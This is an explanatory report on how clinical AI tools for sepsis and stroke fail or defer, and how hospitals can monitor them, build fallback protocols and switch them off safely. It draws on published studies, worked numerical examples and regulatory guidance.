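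*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains how COMPOSER checks whether it should score a patient. The software condenses the patient's measurements, and information about when staff took them, into a short list of numbers. It compares this list with stored lists from earlier patients, some with sepsis and some without. If the new list is not similar enough to the stored ones, the software labels the patient "indeterminate". Otherwise it calculates a risk score.

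Across more than six million assessments, the software labelled about 20% indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. It repeats the assessment as new data arrive, so a median of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis across the groups tested had no score throughout the period that mattered. But the label is common enough to cause trouble. In emergency departments it applied to 14% to 16% of assessments of patients without sepsis, so a department with 30 such patients would have four or five with an indeterminate result at any moment.

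Shashikumar and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious how users should treat indeterminate patients differently from those with a low score. They suggested separating out patients with a lot of missing data, for whom the software could recommend further tests. The alert that Boussina and colleagues describe appears only when the score is above a threshold, so an indeterminate patient apparently looks the same to the nurse as a low-risk one. If so, the check that marks patients as indeterminate prevents false alarms but does not prompt the nurse to take over the decision.

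The alert may still have helped patients. After its introduction, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that Boussina and colleagues expected from earlier trends. Only one of the two hospitals improved significantly, and a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the indeterminate label contributed.

Image tools can test whether a new image is unlike those they were trained on. The chest X-ray program in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* uses four measures to do this, including its highest probability for any diagnosis and the distance between the new image's features and those of the training images. One purpose is to catch an X-ray of a limb uploaded by mistake.

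Testing a tool's ability to recognise unfamiliar images makes it look better than it is when those images are obviously out of place. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on such a test, but the test used only 100 images, half of them brain MRI scans and the other half photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. It did not include a brain MRI blurred by movement, which is much more likely than a photograph to appear in a hospital's scan queue.

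Software may also misread a scan from its usual machine and correctly read an unfamiliar one from a new machine. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which used scans from 73 sites in eight countries, points out that earlier research rarely tested whether these methods detect a program's actual failures. To set the threshold for a warning, a hospital needs examples of its own tool's failures, and a good tool rarely fails. After a software update, the threshold may work less well, and staff may have to find new examples.

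### Deferral when confidence is low

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Some products do flag uncertainty, such as the fracture software in *Small lesion–high risk*, which labels its findings "YES", "DOUBT" or "NO" based on its internal confidence score. A tool that defers gives no answer when its confidence is below a chosen level and passes the case to a clinician.

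The trade-off is between coverage, the share of cases the tool answers, and the error rate among those cases, which shows how far a clinician can trust the answers. As the tool defers more cases, coverage falls, and the error rate should fall too if the tool's confidence tends to be lower on the cases it gets wrong.

Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans, 100 of which show an emergency, and misses 10 of the emergencies. Its developers then make it hand over to clinicians the 80 scans for which its confidence score is lowest. These include 6 of the 10 missed emergencies.

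| | No deferral | 80 scans deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Scans answered | 1,000 | 920 |
| Coverage | 100% | 92% |
| Silent misses | 10 | 4 |
| Silent misses as a share of answered scans | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Scans passed to readers | 0 | 80 |
| Reading time at 5 minutes each | 0 | 400 minutes |

Readers spend about 67 minutes for each of the six emergencies they could now find. If the tool had deferred 80 scans at random, those scans would have contained only 0.8 missed emergencies on average, so in this case the confidence score helps the tool choose which scans to defer.

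In departments where a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the 400 minutes are not extra work, but deferring a scan helps only if it moves up the list, which makes other patients wait longer. In the earlier queueing example, with 10 minutes per scan and a load of 80%, moving another 8% of scans to the front would raise the wait for a patient the tool had missed from about 50 minutes to about 54.

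*READY or Not* (2026) points out that a deferral rate alone doesn't show whether a system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. If nobody opens the 80 deferred scans until morning, the number of late diagnoses rises from the 4 silent misses back to 10.

Three studies on medical images show how much deferral can achieve, although none involved emergencies. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tested it on brain-tumour MRI. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* tested it on 412 eye examinations used to decide who needed an injection for macular degeneration. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested it on liver scans from outside the training data.

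| Test | Coverage after deferral | Errors without deferral | Errors among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-tumour MRI | 95% | 3.6% to 3.8% | About 2% |
| Eye examinations | 78% | 14.8% | 7.7% |
| Liver tumours (complete failures only) | 70% | 28.8% | 7.2% |

In the eye study, 36 of the software's 61 errors were among the 89 deferred examinations, but the other 25 were in examinations that received an automatic recommendation. Among the cases it answered, the software missed about one in six patients who needed an injection.

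The liver program had marked no tumour on 22 of the 35 deferred scans, and all 22 blank results were wrong because the patients had tumours. Deferring blank results is an easy rule for such patients, but stroke software can't use it. Most patients scanned for a suspected stroke have no blocked large artery, so a blank result is normal, and a tool that deferred every one would pass nearly its whole workload back to the radiologist.

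### Why confident errors escape

A confidence score measures how strongly a patient's data favor one answer over another, based on patterns the program has learned, but not whether those patterns apply to that patient. For example, an 80-year-old with sepsis who takes a beta-blocker can have a normal temperature and pulse. Because those readings usually mean no sepsis, they lead the model to wrongly rule it out with high confidence, giving the patient a very low risk score, far from the threshold where the model would defer to a clinician.

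Experiments also show that deferring low-confidence cases works less well on unfamiliar data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested programs on several kinds of altered data and on cancer slides from a different hospital system. As the data moved further from the training examples, the programs became "over-confidently wrong", and deferral no longer separated easy cases from hard ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, the benefit of deferring the least confident 10% of cases shrank to zero as the images changed. For the most overconfident programs, deferral lowered accuracy on the remaining cases.

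A second automated opinion has the same weakness if it covers only borderline cases. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER. When the sepsis score falls between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it. In live use, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25% to 58%, but sensitivity stayed at 71%. The extra check reduced false alarms but did not find more of the missed patients, and patients with confidently low scores never received it.

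Checking every case with separate programs works better. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to look for bleeding on head scans and compared their answers with a commercial tool's, treating disagreement as a sign that the tool might be wrong. The tool missed 60 bleeds on 2,919 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it in 39 of these cases, but all five missed the other 21 bleeds, which were mostly very subtle or easy to confuse with something else.

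The radiologist would not have been warned about all 39, either. When the commercial tool found no bleed, Fang and colleagues lowered its confidence rating only if all five models disagreed with it. Requiring fewer models to disagree would catch more missed bleeds but raise more false alarms. The trade-off also depended on how common bleeds were. At 30%, roughly the rate in the researchers' emergency department, false alarms affected 1.1% of negative results and accuracy could improve by 3.4%. At 5%, their outpatient rate, false alarms affected 1.4% of negative results and accuracy could improve by only 0.4%.

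*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* recommends combining deferral with a test for changed data. Together they should catch patients whose data look unusual, but both might miss the beta-blocker patient, because a normal temperature and pulse are very common.

### How clinicians respond to a deferral

Calculations about deferral rest on the assumption that a clinician handles a deferred case as well as one the tool never touched. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, the AI estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every prediction. For the others, the software replaced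 the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you".

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral stopped the wrong predictions from causing unnecessary treatment. But clinicians missed a needed treatment as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than without AI. They seem to have taken the missing prediction as evidence against the disease, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other diseases.

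Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work accounted for most of the effect. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points among clinicians who had used one. The study was too small to test that difference, and the group that had used such tools also included more physicians and older people. If the difference is real, practice with deferral messages might help.

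The rates in this study can't be transferred directly to scans, but they illustrate the risk. If readers missed 31% of the six deferred emergencies in the worked example, they would find about four. If they missed 42%, they would find three or four. The study also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real tool would show some confident errors, so its results would probably be worse.

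### Information and recommendations in trauma care

If a tool displays the patient's data as well as its own conclusion, the clinician can still work from the data when the conclusion is missing. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of help in an online experiment on the emergency care of injured children.

Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other providers from six health systems took part, and the analysis included 34. They listened to 12 case reports based on real patients, each about a minute and a half long, and had until 30 seconds after each report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In three cases they had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the speaker reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a recommendation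 on each treatment at the end of the report. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| Support | Correct, if settled during the report | Correct, if settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Across all 816 decisions, the odds of a correct answer were 80% higher with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone made no significant difference (1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show that the recommendations caused the improvement. Participants did better with the display that included recommendations even on answers they settled before the recommendation appeared, which suggests that chance or something else about those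 cases contributed to the result.

Neither display changed how long participants took to decide. In about half of the decisions, they chose a first answer after hearing only the ambulance report and the first vital signs. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, they had answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. A deferral message shown as late as these recommendations would also come too late for those decisions.

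Mastrianni and colleagues never took the display away during their experiment, so their results can't show whether seeing the information helps a clinician take over from a failed tool. It may shorten the time needed to rebuild a picture of the patient, since the findings are already in one place. The researchers also noticed that their displays showed whether collected findings were normal but left out important ones that nobody had collected yet. They suggest showing which findings are missing, so that clinicians can judge whether to wait for them.

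### What a handover message should contain

Hospitals already have standard formats for handing patients from one clinician to another, such as SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these formats reduce errors. It also cites a study in which junior doctors made more mistakes because they relied on memory for information that took a long time to look up. A message from a failing tool should therefore include the facts the clinician would otherwise have to look up.

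The table shows two invented messages, one for the stroke scan that never arrived and one for a sepsis score that the software can't update.

| Part of the message | Stroke scan | Sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool checked | Nothing | Heart rate and temperature from 1.00 |
| What it did not check | The whole CT angiogram | Lactate and white cell count, because no results have arrived |
| What is unknown | Whether a large artery is blocked | Whether the patient is on oxygen, and the current risk of sepsis |
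| How much time has passed | 10 minutes since the scan at 2.30 | 65 minutes since the last valid score at 1.05 |

These messages make a missing answer harder to mistake for a reassuring one than "the model defers to you" does. The elapsed time matters because a clinician who sees only "no result" may assume a result is about to arrive. The old sepsis score should disappear from the ward list, or at least be timestamped, so nobody reads it as current.

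Sources can also disagree, for example when the record shows a patient breathing ordinary air but the nurse has reported an oxygen mask. Bishop and colleagues built software that compares system records with a worker's own report, removes outdated facts, marks conflicts and tracks where each fact came from. They tested it on 13 unfinished tasks in a non-medical setting. Its reports were about as useful as those from a language model given the same material, and contained substantially less misinformation. However, the researchers only estimated usefulness and did not watch anyone take over a task.

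The message also needs a recipient and a deadline. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that every monitored fault have a required response, a time limit and a responsible person, because a warning is useless if it comes too late for anyone to act safely. Nurses closed about 6% of COMPOSER's alerts without choosing a response. For a stroke scan, the software could also send the message to the radiologist if the neurologist has not acknowledged it within, say, five minutes.

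### Monitoring accuracy over weeks

These signals concern one patient at a time, but a slow decline in accuracy, such as one caused by a change in the hospital's patients, may be visible only across many patients. The San Diego team keeps a dashboard that shows whether the typical value of each input has moved outside its expected range, which could reveal that a laboratory test's results have stopped arriving. Every two weeks the team also recalculates sensitivity and the share of alerts that were correct, and it has a plan to retrain the model if either falls too far. Shashikumar and colleagues had earlier proposed tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate patients as a further warning.

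Measuring sensitivity takes time because somebody first has to establish which patients had the disease. Small patient numbers add further delay. Suppose a stroke centre treats 10 patients with a blocked large artery every two weeks, and its software's sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%. The expected number of misses rises from one to three. If the centre investigates whenever the software misses three or more, it will overlook the drop in 38% of two-week periods. It would also investigate in 7% of periods when sensitivity was still 90%. A review that detects the drop can protect later patients, but only a signal within minutes could have helped those whose treatment was already delayed.

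In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They argue that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for falls in accuracy, since one can happen without the other.

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, about half of them specialists in clinical information systems. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, and many could describe particular failures, but people had usually discovered these by chance. Most institutions monitored their tools ad hoc. A senior informatics officer at a large academic medical centre recalled that nobody there had monitored anything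 about five years earlier, and that the first improvement was to check each model at least once a year.

Several professions share the work of running these tools, and Owens and colleagues found that none is clearly responsible for maintaining them. They also suggest that hospitals have a reason not to look for problems, because hospitals are not always liable for harm they didn't know about. The interviews can't show how common this is, since the researchers found participants through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations, and all had some connection with academic research. Hospitals without such specialists may well monitor their tools less.

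One participant had worked in the IT department of a medical institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher said the data made no sense.

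## How emergency protocols can plan for the gaps

A notice that nobody has checked a scan helps only if someone is ready to read the scan. Unless the hospital has assigned that job, the neurologist and the radiologist may each assume the other is doing it. A fallback pathway, a written procedure for doing the task without the tool, assigns the job in advance.

Such pathways are probably uncommon for AI tools. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper that draws on discussions with hospital leaders, developers and regulators, reports that no practices for keeping patients safe around clinical AI are in wide use. The protocol described here combines published advice with inferences from the evidence on delays, and no study cited here has tested it as a whole.

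### Building a protocol in order

A hospital can complete the first four steps before anything fails. The rest begin when somebody discovers the fault.

| Step | What it settles | Part of takeover time it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the decisions | Which urgent decisions would slow down without the tool | Noticing |
| 2. Set the longest wait | When staff must act without an alert | Noticing |
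| 3. Name a clinical trigger | Which symptoms or measurements start the work | Noticing |
| 4. Assign the takeover | Who does the task on every shift | Deciding |
| 5. Announce the loss | Who needs to know, and how they will hear | Noticing, for staff who have not yet met the fault |
| 6. Add staff | Who can come in to help | Rebuilding, deciding and acting, if patients are queuing |
| 7. Restore the tool | How staff know that it works again | None, but it ends the gap |
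| 8. Recheck patients | Whom the tool may have missed | Noticing, for patients already waiting |

The list should contain decisions rather than tools, because one tool can affect several decisions. Stroke software influences when someone opens the scan, when the catheter team gets its call and how long other patients' scans wait. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the US government, asks hospitals in its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) to judge whether each piece of work could continue at an acceptable level without its AI system. Hospitals can check this by asking night staff what they would do if no alert came. A neurologist who answers "wait for the phone" depends on the tool. Some tools may not be on anyone's list, since many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated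 inventories of their suppliers, according to the council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026).

A hospital can set the longest tolerable wait for an alert by working back from the target time for treatment. Suppose it wants to begin thrombectomy within 90 minutes of the patient's arrival. If the scan finishes after 20 minutes, reading it takes 5, the decision takes 10, and calling in the team and moving the patient take 45, the total is 80 minutes. That leaves 10 minutes for all delays combined, and a 10-minute wait for an alert would use all of it.

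The clinical trigger has to work without any software. For stroke, it could be sudden trouble speaking or weakness on one side. Blockages at the back of the brain often cause vaguer symptoms, so the hospital might add sudden double vision or loss of balance, though this would lead to more false alarms.

On every shift, the person who takes over from a failed tool should be someone on duty, such as the night radiologist, with a deputy. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that several AI tools may depend on the same underlying model or cloud service and fail together. A radiologist who is the fallback for stroke, bleeding and lung clots could then have three lists to read at once, so the hospital needs to check whether its protocols name the same person.

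*Contingency Planning* (2025), from the US federal office for health information technology (ONC), is a useful model for announcing an outage. It is one of ONC's SAFER Guides, a set of checklists for the safe use of electronic health records. It calls for a way of telling staff about an outage that doesn't use the same network as the records, such as a chain of mobile-phone calls. Email and internet phones don't qualify. The news also belongs in the shift handover, so that staff who start work later hear it.

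Extra staff can make a large difference when patients are queuing. In the earlier model of a reading list, with scans that take 10 minutes and one radiologist working at 80% load, patients wait an average of 40 minutes without the tool. If a second radiologist shares the list, each works at 40% load, and the average wait falls to

10 × 0.4² ÷ (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 2 minutes.

That is about as long as a flagged patient waits when the tool is working. But the second radiologist may need half an hour to arrive, so the call has to go out early.

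Restoring the tool can also cause silent failures. ONC warns that if staff don't restart a data connection properly, data can disappear in transit without notifying users. Staff could test the whole chain by sending through a stored scan with a known blockage and checking that the on-call phone rings. The tool may also send alerts from its backlog about scans that a doctor read hours ago. One person could receive those alerts and compare them with the reports, leaving the on-call phone free for new patients.

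The recheck should go back to the last result the hospital can confirm, which may date from long before anyone noticed the fault. If a feed broke at 11 p.m. and staff discovered it at 3 a.m., a hospital that scans 24 patients a day for suspected stroke would have about four scans to recheck. A radiologist should start with patients who could still benefit from treatment, and someone should phone anyone who went home with a missed blockage. Staff have to enter nurses' paper measurements into the record before doctors rely on new sepsis scores.

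### Down, suspect or unsuited to the patient

When staff know that a tool is down, they should start the fallback at once, even if the supplier promises a repair within minutes. Starting early has few drawbacks, and repairs often take longer than promised. If the record system is down too, staff will need more time to gather the patient's information. ONC recommends a read-only backup copy of the records, updated at least hourly. This copy would still show whether a stroke patient takes a blood thinner, but a blood pressure in it could be an hour old.

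A tool that staff suspect of being wrong needs different handling, because some of its output may still be useful. Suppose stroke software has failed to flag two blocked arteries in one night. The blockages it does flag are probably still real. Under the protocol, staff can act on alerts but treat every unflagged scan as unchecked. The protocol should also stop the software from reordering the radiologist's list, since reordering makes patients with missed blockages wait longer. If staff suspect that software is recommending wrong drug doses, it is safer to hide the recommendations until someone has checked them, because a wrong dose on the screen can mislead people.

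A nurse or doctor who doubts a result should treat the patient on clinical grounds first and report the doubt afterwards.

In the remaining situation, the tool works normally but doesn't suit the patient. There is no outage to announce, so staff need to see the tool's limits where they order the test or read its result. For higher-risk systems, the Health Sector Coordinating Council wants suppliers to document known limitations, failure modes and contraindications. A hospital could turn these into short notices that, for example, the stroke software doesn't check arteries at the back of the brain, or a sepsis score isn't valid until the blood count arrives.

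But notices can't cover every patient the tool is likely to miss. Viz LVO flagged only about half of the blockages in the second segment of the middle cerebral artery, and doctors often can't tell from the symptoms which branch is blocked. The fallback therefore has to cover everyone whose symptoms suggest a stroke, whatever the software reports.

### Who may switch a tool off

An AI system can fail at night, when the people who understand it best are usually asleep. ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), another SAFER Guide, recommends that hospitals give everyone in the IT department written instructions and authority to turn off an AI system at any hour. By contrast, ONC suggests that a few senior people, such as the head of pharmacy or the chief nursing officer, approve urgent safety changes to the record system. It makes sense to require less approval for stopping a tool than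 for changing it, since a hasty change can introduce a new fault that nobody notices.

An IT worker who turns off stroke alerts without telling the neurologist creates the silent failure that the protocol is supposed to prevent. Switching off the tool and phoning the doctor in charge should therefore be a single step. Clinicians need some authority too, because IT staff can see when scans aren't arriving but usually can't tell when the tool's answers are wrong. Any doctor could disregard the tool for one patient, and the senior doctor on duty could order it off for the whole department.

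Some hospitals now design a way to switch off an AI tool before it goes live. In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026), Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, an American hospital group, and other health IT leaders explain why. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals also set safety thresholds in advance, write a plan for pausing or disabling the tool, design a substitute workflow and name the person accountable for the final decision.

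The thresholds should rarely be crossed by chance. In the Swedish study of the Aidoc stroke tool, the software gave no valid result for 7.5% of scans, so one missing result is weak evidence of a general fault. If such failures are unrelated, two in a row will happen about 0.6% of the time, or roughly once a week at 24 scans a day. That rate is acceptable if the response is a call to IT and a warning not to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, but it is far too high if the response is a complete shutdown.

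Wrong answers need a similar rule. Software with a sensitivity of 90% will miss at least two of five blockages 8% of the time and at least three of five 0.9% of the time. An illustrative set of rules for stroke software could look like this:

| Evidence | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One result is overdue | Read that scan without the tool | The named reader |
| Two results in a row are overdue, or the tool missed two of the last five blockages | Warn staff not to rely on missing alerts, and stop the reordering | The senior doctor on duty or IT |
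| The tool missed three of the last five blockages, or attached a result to the wrong patient | Switch it off | The senior doctor on duty or IT |

One result attached to the wrong patient justifies a shutdown because other patients' results may be mixed up too.

Turning the tool back on should require more authority than turning it off. After an AI incident, the Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to find and fix the cause, retest the model against its original benchmarks, and review whether any patients need follow-up. These steps make sense when the tool has given wrong answers. After a brief network fault, though, full revalidation could keep a sound tool offline for days, and a test scan and the patient review would probably be enough.

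Hospitals also find it harder to stop using a tool once staff have built their work around it. In the Becker's Hospital Review article *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production*, Umberto Tachinardi of UC Health in Cincinnati points out that people who dislike a generative AI tool in their private lives can just stop using it. A hospital with a rehearsed fallback should find it easier to switch off a doubtful tool, because its staff already know how to work without it.

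### A stroke protocol with minute limits

The following protocol applies to the invented patient from the beginning of this report, the woman who arrived at 2.10 a.m. unable to speak. The limits are illustrative and don't come from a clinical guideline.

| Time | What happens | Limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | The triage nurse recognises the symptoms and makes a stroke call | 5 min | Any member of staff makes the call |
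| 2.15 | The neurologist answers, and the night radiologist hears that a scan is coming | 5 min | The switchboard rings their deputies |
| 2.30 | The scan ends, and the radiographer who took it phones the radiologist, who stops other work to open it | 2 min | The neurologist opens it on the scanner's own screen |
| 2.32 | The radiologist checks the large arteries, the smaller branches and the back of the brain, then phones the neurologist | 5 min | The deputy radiologist reads the scan |
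| 2.37 | The neurologist decides on treatment and, if necessary, calls in the catheter team | 8 min | A second stroke doctor joins the decision |

The software runs alongside the doctors' work, and they don't wait for it at any step. If it flags a blockage that the radiologist didn't see, the radiologist looks again. The second look is worthwhile because the Aidoc tool found some blockages that radiologists had missed. If the software flags nothing, the doctors carry on as before.

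A negative flag never cancels a clinical stroke call. Only the neurologist can end it, after examining the woman and reviewing the scan and her other results. Even if her large arteries are open, she may have a clot in a smaller artery that a clot-dissolving drug could treat.

In the original case, the radiologist opened the scan at 3.05. Here the radiologist opens it by 2.32, 33 minutes earlier and slightly before a working tool would have sent its alert. IT would still need to repair the stuck queue, but the fault would no longer delay the patient's treatment.

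At the stroke centre in Irvine, the team often read images at the scanner and treatment was no faster with the software, which is some support for this arrangement. However, nobody tested an outage there, and Irvine is a specialised centre with a team on hand.

The protocol is weakest when the radiologist is busy with another emergency. The neurologist may then have to read the scan alone and could overlook a blockage in a small branch, so the hospital should treat "no blockage seen" as provisional until a radiologist confirms it. The hospital should also keep its messaging system separate from the detection software where possible, so that messaging still works if the software fails, because part of the time saved in Houston may have come from the messages.

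### Scheduled checks for sepsis

Sepsis can develop over hours on a ward, with no single event, such as the end of a scan, to prompt a decision. The fallback is to prompt decisions with scheduled checks. Nurses measure breathing, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and alertness, add up points for abnormal values, and phone a doctor when the total passes a limit.

The interval between checks then determines the longest wait. This example assumes a ward of 30 patients and five minutes for each check.

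| Schedule | Average wait until the next check | Longest wait | Nursing time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone every four hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 15 hours |
| Everyone every hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 60 hours |
| The five sickest every hour, the rest every four hours | 30 minutes for the five, 2 hours for the rest | 1 hour for the five, 4 hours for the rest | 22.5 hours |

Much of the time in the first row isn't extra work, because nurses already take these measurements regularly. Checking every patient hourly instead of every four hours would take 45 more hours of nursing time a day, or between five and six eight-hour shifts, so most wards would have to concentrate hourly checks on the sickest patients.

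Waits of this length would be unacceptable for stroke. They are easier to defend for sepsis without shock, where the Korean study found no rise in deaths with each hour that antibiotics were delayed. A patient whose blood pressure drops sharply needs a doctor immediately, even if the schedule allows a wait.

A bedside score can also miss the same sick patients that the software misses. An 80-year-old who takes a beta-blocker and has neither a fever nor a fast pulse will score low on paper too. The protocol should therefore let a nurse call a doctor because a patient seems confused or "not right", and tell staff to take a relative's worry seriously.

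### What existing guidance asks for

Most downtime guidance covers the loss of records or networks, while most AI guidance covers how to approve and monitor tools. A protocol for when a decision tool fails or goes offline has to combine both kinds of guidance.

Siochi, Balter and colleagues (2025), in *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, offer a general framework. They wrote it for medical physicists, who help run scanners and radiotherapy machines, and divided continuity planning into four parts:

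- **Prevention:** identify the essential work, how staff really do it and what could interrupt it, and then reduce those threats.
- **Preparation:** design other ways of working, test them and rehearse them in a cyberattack drill.
- **Response:** assess the damage, tell staff which alternatives to use and decide which patients come first.
- **Recovery:** restore systems to at least their former state, and recover or reconstruct lost data.

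Siochi and colleagues want hospitals to do this quickly enough to keep the effects of an interruption acceptable. Each department would have to work out how many minutes that allows. Their report focuses on cyberattacks and leaves out software bugs and accidental IT errors, such as the stuck queue in the stroke case, although they expect the same ideas to help with those.

| Source | Main requests | AI tools |
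|---|---|---|
| ONC on contingency planning | Paper forms for at least 8 hours, a read-only copy of the records, a yearly unannounced drill, and a written policy that names who is in charge | None of its 13 practices mentions them |
| ONC on organisational responsibilities | Authority to switch off AI at any hour, a procedure for work that depends on it, an inventory and a log of use | Covered in one practice |
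| Siochi and colleagues | Prevention, preparation, response and recovery | Not part of its four case studies |
| ECRI | Readiness for a sudden loss of systems, and plans for detecting failures in AI devices and taking them offline | Covered |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council | Assessment of how much work depends on AI, manual fallbacks, retesting and patient follow-up | The whole subject |

The time limits in ONC's contingency guide suit a record system better than a stroke alert. ONC advises hospitals to activate their backup site, ideally within the first two hours of an unplanned outage. A stroke patient who waited that long could lose much of the benefit of treatment.

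The AI practice in the other guide helps close this gap. ONC compares losing AI with losing the record system and asks for an established procedure for work that has come to depend on AI. On its *SAFER Guides* page, ONC describes the AI material as a key addition to the 2025 edition. But it rates the recommendation's strength as medium and advises small organisations to wait for better evidence.

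Beyond the advice in the table, ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026 Executive Brief* calls more generally for better selection, implementation and monitoring of technology.

These sources agree on the main points, but they don't provide independent evidence that the advice works. Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh were among the main writers of the SAFER Guides, which ONC based on published evidence and expert consensus. The two also wrote recommendations in *JAMA* on the safe use of AI, which Medical Economics describes in *Experts urge safe implementation of AI in health care through new guidance*.

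### Drills and real outages

Written procedures often fail in practice. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 patient-safety reports and found 76 describing events linked to a record-system outage. In 35 of these (46%), either downtime procedures did not exist or staff did not follow them. Only 21 reports (28%) indicated that staff had carried out the procedures successfully.

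The 46% figure counts missing and ignored plans together, so it can't show how often staff failed to follow an existing plan. It probably also overstates how often procedures fail in outages generally, because people file safety reports when something goes wrong. Still, it suggests that having a written policy doesn't guarantee a working fallback.

ONC recommends an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year, a small reference card for clinical staff, and a paper copy of the policy on every unit. But most staff will miss a yearly drill. Someone who works 38 of the week's 168 hours has a 23% chance of being on duty during a drill held at a random time. Four drills a year would give that person a 64% chance of taking part in at least one.

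Drills also need to test whether staff notice that a tool has failed, which isn't possible if the drill begins with an announcement that the system is down. A hospital could add an invented patient with a stored scan, block the alert and time how long it takes someone to open the scan, while real patients' alerts continue as normal. This would measure takeover time directly, and the published evidence on outages largely lacks such measurements.

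Accounts of real attacks show what plans tend to leave out. After malware reached the University of Vermont Medical Center in October 2020, the hospital shut down its records system and lost its phones, email and image storage, according to Siochi and colleagues. The records came back after about a month and radiology viewing after 40 days, so an eight-hour supply of paper forms would have covered very little of the outage. The radiation-oncology staff also lost their patients' contact details and had to collect them as people arrived for cancelled treatments. A hospital that plans to phone patients after an outage needs to keep their numbers outside the systems that could go down.

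A hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's referral network had to work without its computer network after a ransomware attack the same year. Radiologists read images on the scanners' own screens, wrote reports on paper and communicated by phone and fax. This is the closest published example to the stroke protocol's backup, and it shows that doctors can read scans this way. Siochi and colleagues don't report how long the readings took or whether they were less accurate.

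Ransomware had taken down all the affected systems at the Provision Center for Proton Therapy, a cancer clinic in Tennessee, by a Tuesday. Staff then discovered that the proton machines could run on their own using treatment plans stored inside them, and by Friday the clinic was treating 40 patients a day. A drill might have revealed that option before the attack. The stand-alone mode lacked some of the usual safety interlocks, so the clinic asked patients to consent to treatment without them.

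These accounts describe how hospitals improvised after losing many systems. None compares a hospital that had rehearsed with one that hadn't, so while it is reasonable to expect drills to help, the size of the benefit hasn't been measured.

### What a fallback costs

The stroke protocol requires a radiologist to open every suspected stroke scan immediately, even on nights when the software is working. In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 scans, the software missed 10 blockages. At five minutes a scan, reading all 1,000 takes about 83 hours, or more than 8 hours for each missed blockage.

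At 24 scans a day, these readings would take up 8% of the radiologist's time, but most of that isn't extra work, because a radiologist has to read the scans eventually. The main drawback is that each reading interrupts other work, which could delay another patient's report by five minutes or make the radiologist lose track of a half-read scan.

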